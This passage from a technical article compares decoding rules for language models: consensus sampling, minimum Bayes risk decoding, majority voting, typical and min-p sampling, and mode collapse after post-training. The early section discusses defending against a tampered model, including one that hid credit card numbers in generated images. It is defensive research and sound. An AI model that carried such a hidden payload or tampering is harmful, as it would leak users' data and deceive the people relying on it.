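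(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm rejects an answer y, it tries again with a new random model, and after R rejections it gives no answer. For any set of unsafe answers, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

In the second version of the code-review example, warnings make up 25% of reviews, long approvals 65%, and "Looks fine." 10%. Suppose two models have learned this distribution perfectly, and someone has tampered with a third so that it always writes "Looks fine." Picking a model at random and sampling from it gives "Looks fine." 40% of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling accepts "Looks fine." with probability 0.10/0.40 = 25%, and any other review with probability 75%. Among the reviews it returns, 18% are "Looks fine.", 23% are warnings and 59% are long approvals. These shares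 are much closer to the expert's, though not the same.

However, the algorithm sometimes abstains. The probability that it abstains after R rounds is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is calculated by averaging the s lowest probabilities for each possible answer and then adding up those averages. Here Z is 55%, so the algorithm abstains 45% of the time with one round and 9% with three.

Long answers make abstention far more common, because even safe models may rarely agree on exact wording. If two safe models each make 200 choices between two synonyms, and one picks the first synonym 60% of the time while the other picks it 40%, their distributions over whole texts overlap by only about 0.4%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified outputs. Asking for a verdict in a fixed form therefore suits both consensus sampling and mode-seeking.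 Neither method corrects a mistake that every model has learned from the same expert.

The main demonstration used images. One of three sources hid a credit card number in its normal-looking pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The source that hid the number was easy to catch because it assigned its own pictures a probability of 1.

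A reply from December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes a version that always answers. If all R candidates fail, it keeps up to s of them, those with the highest acceptance probabilities. From these it returns the one for which the sum of the k − s highest model probabilities is largest. The bound on risk then has an extra term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

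where ρ is the chance that this last step returns an unsafe answer. The extra term is small if the models overlap enough or the algorithm runs for enough rounds. For long texts with little overlap, it can be almost as large as ρ itself, and the guarantee then says very little.

In the code-review example with three rounds, the last step returns "Looks fine." about 74% of the time, because the tampered model gives it a probability of 1. A rule that favors the most confident models restores the tampered model's influence.

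In the reply's simulations, the new method raised the share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model from 12.6% to 77.4% and cut abstentions from 75.8% to zero. But the share that ended with an answer from an unsafe model also rose, from 11.7% to 22.6%. The original method was therefore safer where abstaining is acceptable, such as when a human can step in.

### Rare mistakes and stray words

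The main objection to faithful sampling is that it reproduces the expert's mistakes, including rare ones when a system draws thousands of reviews. Choosing the most probable answer can remove such mistakes, as the chess models suggest, but when a mistake is itself the most probable answer, the system will repeat it every time.

Real models also make mistakes that the expert would not, such as the stray words in text sampled from GPT-2. The guarantee of indistinguishability does not cover text with such mistakes.

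Nucleus sampling removes many stray words, but it can also remove rare verdicts. Suppose an expert would answer "flaw" 4% of the time and "no flaw" otherwise, and a model matches those probabilities. Nucleus sampling at 95% keeps only "no flaw", so the model never gives the warning. Using the lowest probability that several models assign to each word is more selective. A word that only one model makes too likely gets a low probability, while a rare warning to which every model assigns 4% stays at 4%.

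Sampling can also only reproduce what the model still contains, and further training may have changed its distribution.

### Ten samples instead of one

A single sample is a poor way to learn what an expert thinks. In the second version of the code-review example, a reader who sees only one sampled review has a 75% chance of missing the warning about the flaw.

The chance that at least one of ten independent samples names the flaw is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The number of samples that name the flaw also helps distinguish this expert from the one in the first version, who names it in 60% of reviews.

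| Warnings among ten samples | Expert warns 25% of the time | Expert warns 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 0.01% |
| One to four | 86.6% | 16.6% |
| Five or more | 7.8% | 83.4% |

Ten samples take ten times as much compute to generate, and someone has to read or sort them. Acting whenever any one sample contains a warning also produces more false alarms. If the expert wrongly objects to sound changes 5% of the time, at random, ten samples contain at least one false warning about 40% of the time. And if the expert would notice a flaw only once in a hundred reviews, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the warning at least once.

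## The case for the answer that agrees best with the others

When nobody has time to read ten sampled reviews, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can reduce them to one. It returns the answer that agrees best, on average, with the other answers the model might give. An empty answer can be the most probable single text, but it scores badly under MBR because it resembles almost nothing else the model would write.

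### How the rule works

MBR decoding needs a utility function u(h, y), which measures how good a candidate answer h would be if y were the right answer. The function might count shared words, compare meanings, or check whether two answers reach the same conclusion. The rule chooses

y* = argmax over h of Σ P(y | x) × u(h, y)

where the sum runs over every answer y that the model might give to the question x. The name comes from statistics, where risk means expected loss. Minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected utility.

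Nobody can add up all possible answers, so samples have to represent them. Eikema and Aziz used this procedure:

1. Draw S answers by ancestral sampling.
2. Take each answer in turn as the candidate and compute its utility against every sample.
3. Average the utilities for each candidate.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose nine of ten sampled translations share half their words with one another, and the tenth is blank. Each real translation agrees 50% with the eight other real ones and not at all with the blank, so its average agreement with the other nine samples is 0.44. The blank's average is zero. A rare bad sample does little harm because few other samples agree with it.

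Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the mode is a special case of this rule, in which the utility is 1 when two texts match exactly and 0 otherwise. A candidate's expected utility is then its own probability, and a good paraphrase of it adds nothing to that total, just as nonsense would add nothing.

### The number of comparisons

With S samples, the procedure makes S² comparisons, or 900 for 30 samples and 16,384 for 128. If the utility is the same in both directions and no answer is compared with itself, 30 samples need only 435. The comparisons take little compute when the utility counts words, but when each one is a call to a language model, comparing the answers can take longer than generating them.

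*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) describes two ways to reduce the computation. One is to use approximate algorithms, which lower the number of comparisons from about S² to about S log S. The other is to start with a few samples and keep doubling the number until the same answer wins twice in a row. One can also filter the candidates first with a score computed once per answer.

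More samples give a better estimate, but with diminishing returns. Jinnai cites a proof that, under mild assumptions, the shortfall in expected utility shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many samples and, if every sample is compared with every other, about sixteen times as many comparisons.

### From speech recognition to neural translation

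Early speech recognisers chose the most probable sentence, although researchers judged them by the number of wrong words. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) recounts how Goel and Byrne (2000) instead chose the transcript with the lowest expected word error rate. They estimated the probabilities from a lattice, a compact network of likely transcripts, and their method made consistently fewer errors on a standard set of telephone conversations.

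Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, brought the rule to translation. They tried several measures of error on Chinese-English translation, from simple differences in wording to differences in grammatical structure. Shafran and Byrne (2004), in *Task-Specific Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding using Learned Edit Distance*, learned the measure of error from data, which improved speech recognition by about one percentage point over the most probable transcript and by 0.6 points over an untrained measure.

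Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney report in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors* that, in speech recognition, MBR decoding often makes the same decision as choosing the most probable text. The two must agree when one text has more than half the probability and the loss is a distance, such as the number of word edits. Choosing a different text, d edits away, adds d edits to the distance from the majority text. It saves at most d edits against each of the others, which together have less than half the probability, so the expected distance is higher. With such a loss, MBR decoding can therefore change the answer only when no text has more than half the probability, as is usually the case for long answers.

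For neural translation, Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples per sentence and used the similarity score METEOR as the utility. The table gives METEOR scores on their test sets. The last column shows the score from picking the best of the 30 samples by comparing each with the human translation.

| Languages paired with English | One sample | Beam search | MBR decoding | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
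| German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |
| All | 22.4 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 32.0 |

MBR decoding was much better than a single sample, but it beat beam search in only two of the six directions, English to Nepali and English to Sinhala. Even this comparison is somewhat biased towards MBR decoding, because it chose its translations using METEOR, which was also the evaluation metric. Still, MBR decoding did about as well as beam search without searching for probable texts, so the samples must contain useful information about what a good translation looks like.

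### Majority voting

Voting is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 when two responses reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann prove in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) that the best choice is then the most common final answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Voting still seeks a mode, but it does so among final answers, so different wordings of the same answer are counted together.

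The expected loss is one minus the winning answer's share of the votes. If that answer has 60% of the votes, a further sample would disagree with it 40% of the time. Tomov and colleagues use this loss to measure the model's uncertainty. Counting votes takes one pass through the samples, with no need to compare them in pairs.

The same approach works for lists. If the loss is the number of items on which two lists differ, the best list contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples, and it may differ from every sampled list. For example, suppose an expert's reviews mention a missing test 80% of the time, a slow loop 55% of the time, and a security flaw 25% of the time. The best list includes the first two and leaves out the security flaw, however serious it is, because the loss counts every item equally.

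### Tests on speech and instructions

Jinnai tested sampled MBR decoding on modern speech recognition systems, with the word-overlap score BLEU as the utility. On recordings of people reading books aloud, beam search with OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 got about 3.6% of words wrong. MBR decoding lowered this to 3.1% with four samples and 2.9% with 64. With loud background noise, the error rate fell from 8.1% to 5.7%.

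On noisy recordings of meetings, however, the error rate rose from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many of the utterances were a single word, such as "yeah". Under BLEU, "yeah" and "yes" don't match at all, so the candidates can all get similar scores, making the choice between them nearly arbitrary. A short verdict in an expert's review could cause the same problem for a utility that counts shared words.

Long answers to open-ended requests are a harder test, since many good answers share few words. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a seven-billion-parameter judge model as the utility. The judge rated each candidate answer from 1 to 5, given the request and another sample as a reference. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding for five Llama models. AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are percentage win rates against GPT-4's answers,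 and MT-Bench scores are out of ten.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Best of 30, rated by the judge without a reference | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR, shared words | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR, similarity of text embeddings | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| MBR, rated by the judge against the other samples | +3.62 | +0.28 |

The same judge was about twice as useful when it could compare an answer with other samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that judging is easier with a reference and that averaging many ratings reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes. The embedding result shows that a poorly chosen utility function can make MBR decoding worse than greedy decoding. The gains were larger for writing than for mathematics and programming.

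Wu and colleagues drew these samples at a temperature of 0.3, not from the models' full distributions. For Llama-2-70b, results improved as the temperature rose, but worsened quickly above 1.

To avoid the computation needed to compare samples, Wu and colleagues also trained models on the results of MBR decoding. For each request, training raised the probability of the best-scoring sample relative to the worst. After three rounds, a 13-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding won 15.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. Before this training, it had won 8.2% with greedy decoding and 13.6% with MBR decoding. But such training moves the model's distribution towards what the judge rates highly, so it is less suitable for a model meant to predict a particular expert.

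### Compromises between different kinds of answer

An answer that agrees fairly well with all the others may still be a bad one. In the example of the racing driver who steers either left or right around an obstacle, suppose 49% of a model's samples steer 10 degrees left, 49% steer 10 degrees right, and 2% go straight ahead. If the loss is the squared difference in angle, steering left or right has an expected loss of 198 and going straight ahead has one of 98. MBR decoding therefore picks straight ahead, and the car hits the obstacle. If two actions instead count as agreeing only when they are within five degrees of each other, left and right each score 0.49 and straight ahead scores 0.02, so MBR decoding picks left or right.

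Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found similar compromises in text. In one example, the prompt for a customer-service model called for either router repair instructions or an email to request a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR decoding selected a reply that mixed the two.

To measure the problem, researchers generated 350,000 responses of known kinds, such as questions and statements, or lists and paragraphs. The response that agreed best with the others overall also agreed best with those of its own kind in 36.3% of cases with one common utility and 48.3% with another.

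They tested three changes to the utility:

- ignoring any similarity below a threshold
- grouping the responses by kind and choosing only within the largest group
- giving less weight to comparisons between responses of different kinds

Grouping raised the share of winners that were best of their kind by 37 and 28 percentage points for the two utilities, and weighting raised it slightly more. The threshold raised it by only 12 and 6 points.

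The effect on ordinary requests was less consistent. On single-turn MT-Bench requests, the threshold raised a 13-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, a gain of only 11 requests out of 80. On two-turn conversations, it lowered the win rate from 71.3% to 70.0%. The judge was a small model, and such high win rates for a modest open model against GPT-4o suggest that the judge was lenient or biased.

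If a reviewer's opinions differ from one review to the next, these changes would avoid a vague review halfway between approval and warning. But choosing from the largest group would exclude every warning whenever approvals are more common.

### Flaws in the measure of agreement

The main objection to MBR decoding is that flaws in the utility function carry over to its output. If the function fails to penalize some kind of error, choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to select answers with that error.

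*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this on translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 128 samples per passage. Using MetricX, a learned measure of translation errors, as the utility lowered the average MetricX error score from 1.58 with greedy decoding to 0.66. Scores on XCOMET-XXL, another learned measure, also improved, but BLEU worsened from 26.4 to 18.1.

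When people rated the translations using a professional-style error scheme, their ratings showed that the learned measures had overestimated quality. Across 400 passages in each of six language pairs, MBR decoding with a single measure was generally no better than greedy decoding, and sometimes significantly worse. It tended to make translations into widely used languages more fluent, but it made translations less accurate for most language pairs.

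In one Chinese text, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it has not but can ship in the afternoon. With either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL as the utility, MBR decoding chose a fluent translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because measures such as MetricX compare a translation with other samples and not with the source text, so a fluent mistake that many samples share counts as agreement.

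Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues think their result may differ because they used better models, whose greedy output is already fluent and leaves less room for improvement. They used only one rater per translation and one translation model, so other raters or models may give different results. But their results show that scoring the output with a second automatic measure is not a reliable check, because similar measures can miss the same errors.

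To remedy this, they combined several measures, ranking the 128 candidates under each one and choosing the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters found significantly fewer or milder errors with the best combination than with greedy decoding, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. In the example of the late order, it avoided the false claim about stock. A combination works if its measures have different flaws, but it cannot correct an error that all of them miss.

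Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, point out that many measures of agreement give different results when the candidate and the reference trade places. For example, every word of a one-line warning might appear in a long review, while only a twentieth of the review's words appear in the warning. A measure of word overlap would then score their agreement at 100% in one direction and 5% in the other. Sakai and colleagues propose using both directions with adjustable weights, but the best weights differed from one measure to another.

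Even a perfect utility would not correct the model's errors. As Jinnai notes, if a model's answers are systematically too short, the answer closest to the centre of its distribution will also be too short.

### Choosing among written peer reviews

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, tested a related rule on a task close to code review. They had three language models write reviews of scientific papers, with 64 sampled reviews per paper and model. Human reviewers often disagree about the overall score a paper deserves, so Daheim and Gurevych averaged the utility over possible scores instead of over other reviews:

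y* = argmax over y of Σ P(s | x) × u(y, s)

Here x is the paper, s is a score a reviewer might give it, and u(y, s) is a judge model's rating of the review y, assuming s is the right score. With five possible scores, 64 reviews need 320 ratings instead of 4,096 comparisons. Considering only plausible scores reduced the number of ratings by a further third on one set of papers and by half on another.

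A separate model rated the selected reviews from 1 to 4 on four qualities, including how helpful they were and whether authors could act on them. The selected reviews scored higher than randomly sampled ones on all four qualities, for all three models and both sets of papers. Most gains were small, and the largest was for Mistral's reviews, whose rating for actionable advice rose from 1.79 to 2.18. This happened even though the model that predicted the scores was right only about 30% of the time. The ratings measure how useful a review seems, not whether it reports the faults that human reviewers would find.

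Daheim and Gurevych also tried a more cautious rule, which chooses the review with the highest rating under the least favourable plausible score. It did worse than the averaging rule in most comparisons, and with Mistral it got worse as the number of samples grew. On a second task, responding to students' mistakes in mathematics, it did worse than random sampling. The least favourable assumption there was often that the tutor should give a generic reply or tell the student the answer, so the rule selected replies of that kind. Guarding against the worst case regardless of its probability can therefore produce the generic answers that MBR decoding is supposed to avoid.

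### The code reviewer under three utilities

Suppose two of the code reviewer's possible reviews agree if they give the same verdict. In the first version of the example, every warning then has an expected utility of 0.60 and every approval, including "Looks fine.", has 0.40, so MBR decoding returns a warning. The thirty wordings of the warning tie, so the choice among them is arbitrary, but each names the flaw.

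In the second version, approvals score 0.75 and warnings 0.25, so the rule returns an approval and the warning disappears.

If the system draws only eleven reviews and follows the majority, it still approves the change about 25% of the time in the first version. With 101 reviews, this falls to about 2%. In the second version, a majority of eleven reviews contains the warning only about 3% of the time. A single sampled review would contain it 25% of the time, so a minority concern is much less likely to appear in the result of a vote than in one review drawn at random.

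The result also depends on what counts as the same verdict. Suppose the 60% of reviews with warnings are split among three flaws, 20% each. If warnings count as the same verdict only when they name the same flaw, approval wins with 40%, although most reviews report a problem.

A utility can also take into account that missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed flaw cost c, and let p be the probability that the expert warns. Approving then has an expected cost of p × c, and warning has one of 1 − p. The rule warns if

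p > 1 / (1 + c)

With c = 1, this rule is the majority vote. With c = 5, it selects the warning whenever p is above one-sixth. In the second version, the expected loss is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 for approving and 0.75 for warning, so the rule selects the warning again.

| Utility | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | "Looks fine." (0.10 against 0.02) | "Looks fine." (0.10 against 0.01) |
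| Same verdict | Warning (0.60 against 0.40) | Approval (0.75 against 0.25) |
| A missed flaw costs five times as much as a false alarm | Warning (cost 0.40 against 3.00) | Warning (cost 0.75 against 1.25) |

The model's probabilities are the same in all three rows. They do not determine c, which has to be set by judging how much harm a missed flaw would do and how much time a false alarm would waste. In the second version, any c above 3 restores the warning. But if the expert wrongly objects to sound changes 5% of the time, any c above 19 makes the system warn about every sound change.

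## The case for sampling only typical words

Unlike minimum Bayes risk decoding, typical sampling doesn't need many samples or a way to compare them. It writes one answer, token by token, and at each step leaves out tokens that are much more predictable or much more surprising than average. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues proposed this rule in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) to make generated text more like human text.

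### Saying neither too little nor too much

The argument starts from the idea that speakers want to get a message across quickly without causing misunderstandings. A very predictable word adds almost nothing to the message, and a very surprising one may confuse the listener. Meister and colleagues therefore expect each word's surprisal to be close to the average surprisal at that point in the text, which is the entropy of the next-word distribution.

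The entropy, or average surprisal, of the next word changes with the context. After "once upon a", nearly everyone continues with "time", so the entropy is close to zero and "time" is the natural choice. After "the thief's name was", the entropy is high, and a natural continuation has several bits of surprisal. The surprisal of natural text can therefore rise and fall, as Holtzman and colleagues found in human writing, provided it follows the entropy.

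To test this, Meister and colleagues measured the gap between surprisal and entropy for each word of human text in three tasks. The gaps clustered around zero. This is weaker support than it seems, because an accurate model's average gap is zero by definition, whatever people's habits are. The narrowness of the cluster is better evidence, although nearly certain words also make it narrower.

### The rule and the most probable token

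At each step, typical sampling works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy H of the model's next-token distribution.
2. For each token, compute the distance between its surprisal and the entropy, | −log₂ p − H |.
3. Starting with the smallest distance, collect tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of the collected tokens to add up to one, and draw one of them.

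Top-k and nucleus sampling share the last step but collect tokens in order of probability, so they always keep the most probable token.

Typical sampling may exclude the most probable token. Suppose one token has a probability of 20% and eighty others have 1% each. The first has a surprisal of 2.3 bits, each of the others has 6.6 bits, and the entropy is 5.8 bits. The rare tokens are closer to the entropy, so with τ at 80% or less the rule never picks the most probable token. If one token instead has nearly all the probability, its surprisal and the entropy are both close to zero, and the rule keeps it.

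### Typical words and typical texts

With only two options, the more probable one always has the surprisal nearer to the entropy. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.74 bits, tails has 1.32, and the entropy is 0.97. With τ at 60% or less, typical sampling therefore picks heads on every flip, and 100 flips produce 100 heads, which is the mode and lies far outside the typical set.

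Meister and colleagues prove that, for independent draws, a text belongs to the typical set if every token's information content is within a fixed margin of the entropy. But step 3 has to collect a share of the probability, even if that means including tokens far outside any such margin. Aboulalaâ describes a version with a fixed margin but considers the margin hard to tune. With a margin of 0.1 bits, that version would exclude both heads and tails.

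Ancestral sampling produces typical texts without any such rule. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that in a long text sampled from a language model, the average surprisal per token almost certainly comes close to the average entropy of the distributions the tokens came from, as very predictable and very surprising tokens balance out. Unlike the older theorem, theirs does not assume that the text's statistics stay the same over time, so it covers real models.

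Typical sampling removes tokens of both kinds. This makes sense only if the model is wrong about them or if readers are better off without them. Meister and colleagues give the first reason, presenting the rule as a patch for models that may misestimate the probabilities of rare words.

### Ratings of stories and summaries

Meister and colleagues tested the rule on stories by GPT-2 and news summaries by BART, another language model from 2019. For each rule and task, five people rated each of 200 texts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, coherence and relevance. The researchers also measured repetition as the average share of tokens that had already occurred shortly before.

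| Source of the text | Stories: rating | Stories: repetition | Summaries: rating | Summaries: repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 4.12 | 0.28 | 4.31 | 0.13 |
| Ancestral sampling | 4.13 | 0.26 | 4.29 | 0.14 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 0.35 | 4.31 | 0.16 |
| Nucleus, 90% | 4.09 | 0.35 | 4.26 | 0.17 |
| Nucleus, 95% | 4.13 | 0.30 | 4.26 | 0.15 |
| Typical, τ = 20% | 4.15 | 0.30 | 4.27 | 0.14 |
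| Typical, τ = 95% | 4.13 | 0.31 | 4.32 | 0.15 |

The ratings differ little between decoding rules. The standard errors are 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, and the raters scored some machine stories above the human ones. Beam search had the highest rating for summaries, at 4.35.

Typical sampling produced less repetition than top-k sampling, and about as much as nucleus sampling at 95%. Its clearer advantage was that it was less sensitive to its setting. Most values of its parameter τ kept repetition near the human level, while many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling made the stories degenerate into repetition.

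One result counts against typical sampling as a way to imitate people. With τ at 20%, it produced the stories that people rated highest, but as a collection those stories were less like human writing than the stories from any other rule or setting. Meister and colleagues measured this with MAUVE, which scores how closely a collection of generated texts matches a collection of human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical sampling at this setting scored 0.78 for stories and 0.72 for summaries, while every other rule and setting scored between 0.88 and 0.99.

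### Min-p sampling and the dispute over its evidence

Typical sampling did not replace nucleus sampling. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, write that rules based on entropy have seen limited use because they are harder to implement and tune, and the gains often don't justify the trouble. More attention has gone to min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's:

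p(token) ≥ b × p(most probable token)

They recommend setting b between 0.05 and 0.1. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the dispersion of something. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, but at a temperature of 3 this falls to 34.4%. With b = 0.1, the threshold is a tenth of that, or 3.44%, so min-p sampling keeps "light" and "sunlight" and drops "water", which has a probability of 3.4%. Nucleus sampling at 90% keeps "water" and several other wrong words.

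In tests on Mistral 7B, min-p and nucleus sampling performed about equally at a temperature of 0.7, but min-p did much better at higher temperatures. At 1.5, the model solved 18.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with min-p sampling and 0.7% with nucleus sampling. With min-p at 0.7, however, it had solved 35.2%. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, it scored 26.3% with min-p and 6.5% with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 2, while guessing would score 25%. Min-p sampling therefore prevented a collapse at high temperatures, but a lower temperature would also have prevented it.

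Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the original human study of min-p sampling had left out a third of its scores, those for sampling without truncation. When they included these scores, min-p was significantly better in five of twelve comparisons of quality and diversity, but in only one after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a new human study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p scored highest in that study only under conditions where every sampling rule did worse than it did at ordinary temperatures.

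The critics also ran GSM8K with 31 temperatures and up to six settings per rule, and compared each rule's best score from the same number of attempts. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of 18 models, and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. In a repeat of the test with a different prompt format, min-p sampling did better for two models.

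The two sides partly disagree about what a fair comparison is. Nguyen and colleagues compare rules at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each rule at its best. The second comparison is more useful for someone free to choose the temperature, and it suggests the rules perform about equally when tuned equally. Schaeffer and colleagues call for more research before accepting this as a general conclusion, and their large test covered only school mathematics.

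Later results fit the same pattern. *p-less Sampling* (2025) tested Llama3-70b with min-p sampling and with eta sampling, a rule based on entropy. On one reasoning test, the two scores were within a point of each other at four of five temperatures. At the highest temperature, the model scored 81.2% with min-p sampling and 25.7% with eta sampling. Ding and colleagues propose a rule that cuts off the list of tokens at a steep drop in the model's scores, before the temperature has any effect. They classify typical sampling as sensitive to temperature but do not test it. Neither side of the min-p dispute tested typical sampling, so there is little evidence of how well it works with recent models.

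### Probability against reward in aligned models

One comparison that does include typical sampling concerns aligned models, which developers have trained further to produce answers that people prefer. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the distribution that such training aims for:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p is the model before this training, r(y) is a reward model's score for the text y, β sets how far the training may move the model from p, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

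log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

The average of log q(y) is almost the same in every large collection of texts sampled from q, for the same reason that nearly all runs of coin flips are typical. The averages of log p(y) and r(y)/β must therefore add up to nearly the same total in each collection, so a collection with a higher average reward has texts that are less probable on average under the original model. With β = 0.1, for example, a rise of 1 in average reward goes with a fall of 10 in average log-probability.

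Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 texts from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on human preferences for helpful answers. They used top-k, nucleus, eta and typical sampling at five temperatures, then resampled the texts into large collections. Across the collections, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93.

The sampling rule determined where a collection fell on this line. At a temperature of 1, every truncation rule, including typical sampling, produced more probable texts with lower average reward than ancestral sampling. Higher temperatures had the opposite effect. A developer can therefore adjust the balance somewhat, but "quality" here means the reward model's score, which can be wrong.

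For individual texts the relationship was reversed, with a positive rank correlation of 0.38. A stricter cut-off lowered the average score in these tests, but a developer who noticed that more probable answers tended to score better might expect it to raise the average.

### The code reviewer under five rules

The code-review example shows how differently these rules can treat the same distribution. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each whole review as one choice. In the first version, "Looks fine." has a probability of 10% and a surprisal of 3.32 bits. The other 45 wordings have 2% each and a surprisal of 5.64 bits. The entropy is

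0.10 × 3.32 + 0.90 × 5.64 = 5.41 bits

The surprisal of each longer review is 0.23 bits from the entropy, while that of "Looks fine." is 2.09 bits from it. With τ at 90%, typical sampling selects the 45 longer reviews first, reaches 90% of the probability, and drops "Looks fine."

| Rule, first version | "Looks fine." | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 10% | 60% |
| Nucleus, 90% | 11% | 56–67%, depending on how ties break |
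| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 10% | 60% |
| Min-p, b = 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| Typical, τ = 90% | 0% | 67% |
| Typical, τ = 95% | 10% | 60% |

Typical sampling with τ at 90% has the same effect as blocking "Looks fine.", but nobody has to identify the bland answer beforehand. The result depends heavily on τ. At 95%, the longer reviews don't add up to enough of the probability, so the rule also keeps "Looks fine." and changes nothing.

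Real systems apply the rule to tokens, which can make the result much worse. Suppose again that warnings, long approvals and "Looks fine." each begin with a different word, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The entropy of the first word is then 1.30 bits. The word that begins a long approval has the closest surprisal, at 1.74 bits. With τ at 20%, typical sampling keeps only that word, so the system never gives a warning, although the expert gives one in 60% of reviews.

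### Bland answers, rare warnings and whole texts

Typical sampling offers some protection against degenerate output. If the end token has a probability of one in a million at the start of an answer, its surprisal is about 20 bits, far above the entropy of any first-token distribution, so typical sampling would normally exclude a blank answer. Nucleus sampling usually would too. Neither rule can break a loop once the model assigns the next repetition a probability near one, because the entropy is then close to zero and the repeated token counts as typical.

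The rule also uses only probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a rare mistake from a rare warning. When the answer is a fixed verdict, "flaw" or "no flaw", typical sampling with τ at 95% removes a warning that the expert gives 4% of the time, as nucleus sampling does. With τ at 20%, it would remove one that the expert gives 25% of the time. But a harmful answer in ordinary words may pass at every step.

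Rescaling the probabilities at each step can also change how whole texts rank by probability. Tan and colleagues point out that a text can become less probable than one the rule scores lower. Suppose an answer begins with A or B, at 50% each. After A, there are two continuations at 50% each. After B, there is one at 40%, one at 10%, and ten at 5%. Top-k sampling with k = 2 leaves each answer that begins with A at 25%, but raises the most probable answer that begins with B from 20% to 40%, because it removes continuations that held half of the probability after B.

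These changes can build up over a long text. With τ at 95%, the rule can multiply a token's probability by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, at each step. Over 200 tokens, the probability of a text can grow by a factor of up to about 28,500. In the worst case, a kind of harmful review that the expert would write one time in a million could then make up almost 3% of the output.

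## Whether a post-trained model still holds the expert's distribution

Sampling reproduces the proportions in a model's distribution, but post-training can change those proportions. Post-training is the training that follows text prediction, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It often causes mode collapse, a loss of variety in the model's distribution. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that Gemma-3 gives one of the same four cities 75% of the time when asked to name a city.

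Sampling from a post-trained model cannot recover the expert's distribution if post-training has changed it. Suppose the code reviewer warns of a flaw in 25% of reviews, and post-training lowers the model's probability of a warning to 1%. Ten ancestral samples then have about a 10% chance of including a warning, down from 94% at the reviewer's true rate. Someone who draws 300 samples can expect about three warnings, and would conclude that the expert almost never objects. Minimum Bayes risk decoding and typical sampling use the same altered distribution, so they don't restore the warnings either.

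### The two directions of KL divergence

Text prediction minimises the forward KL divergence, from the human writers' distribution to the model's. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse divergence, from the model's distribution to a target that depends on the reward.

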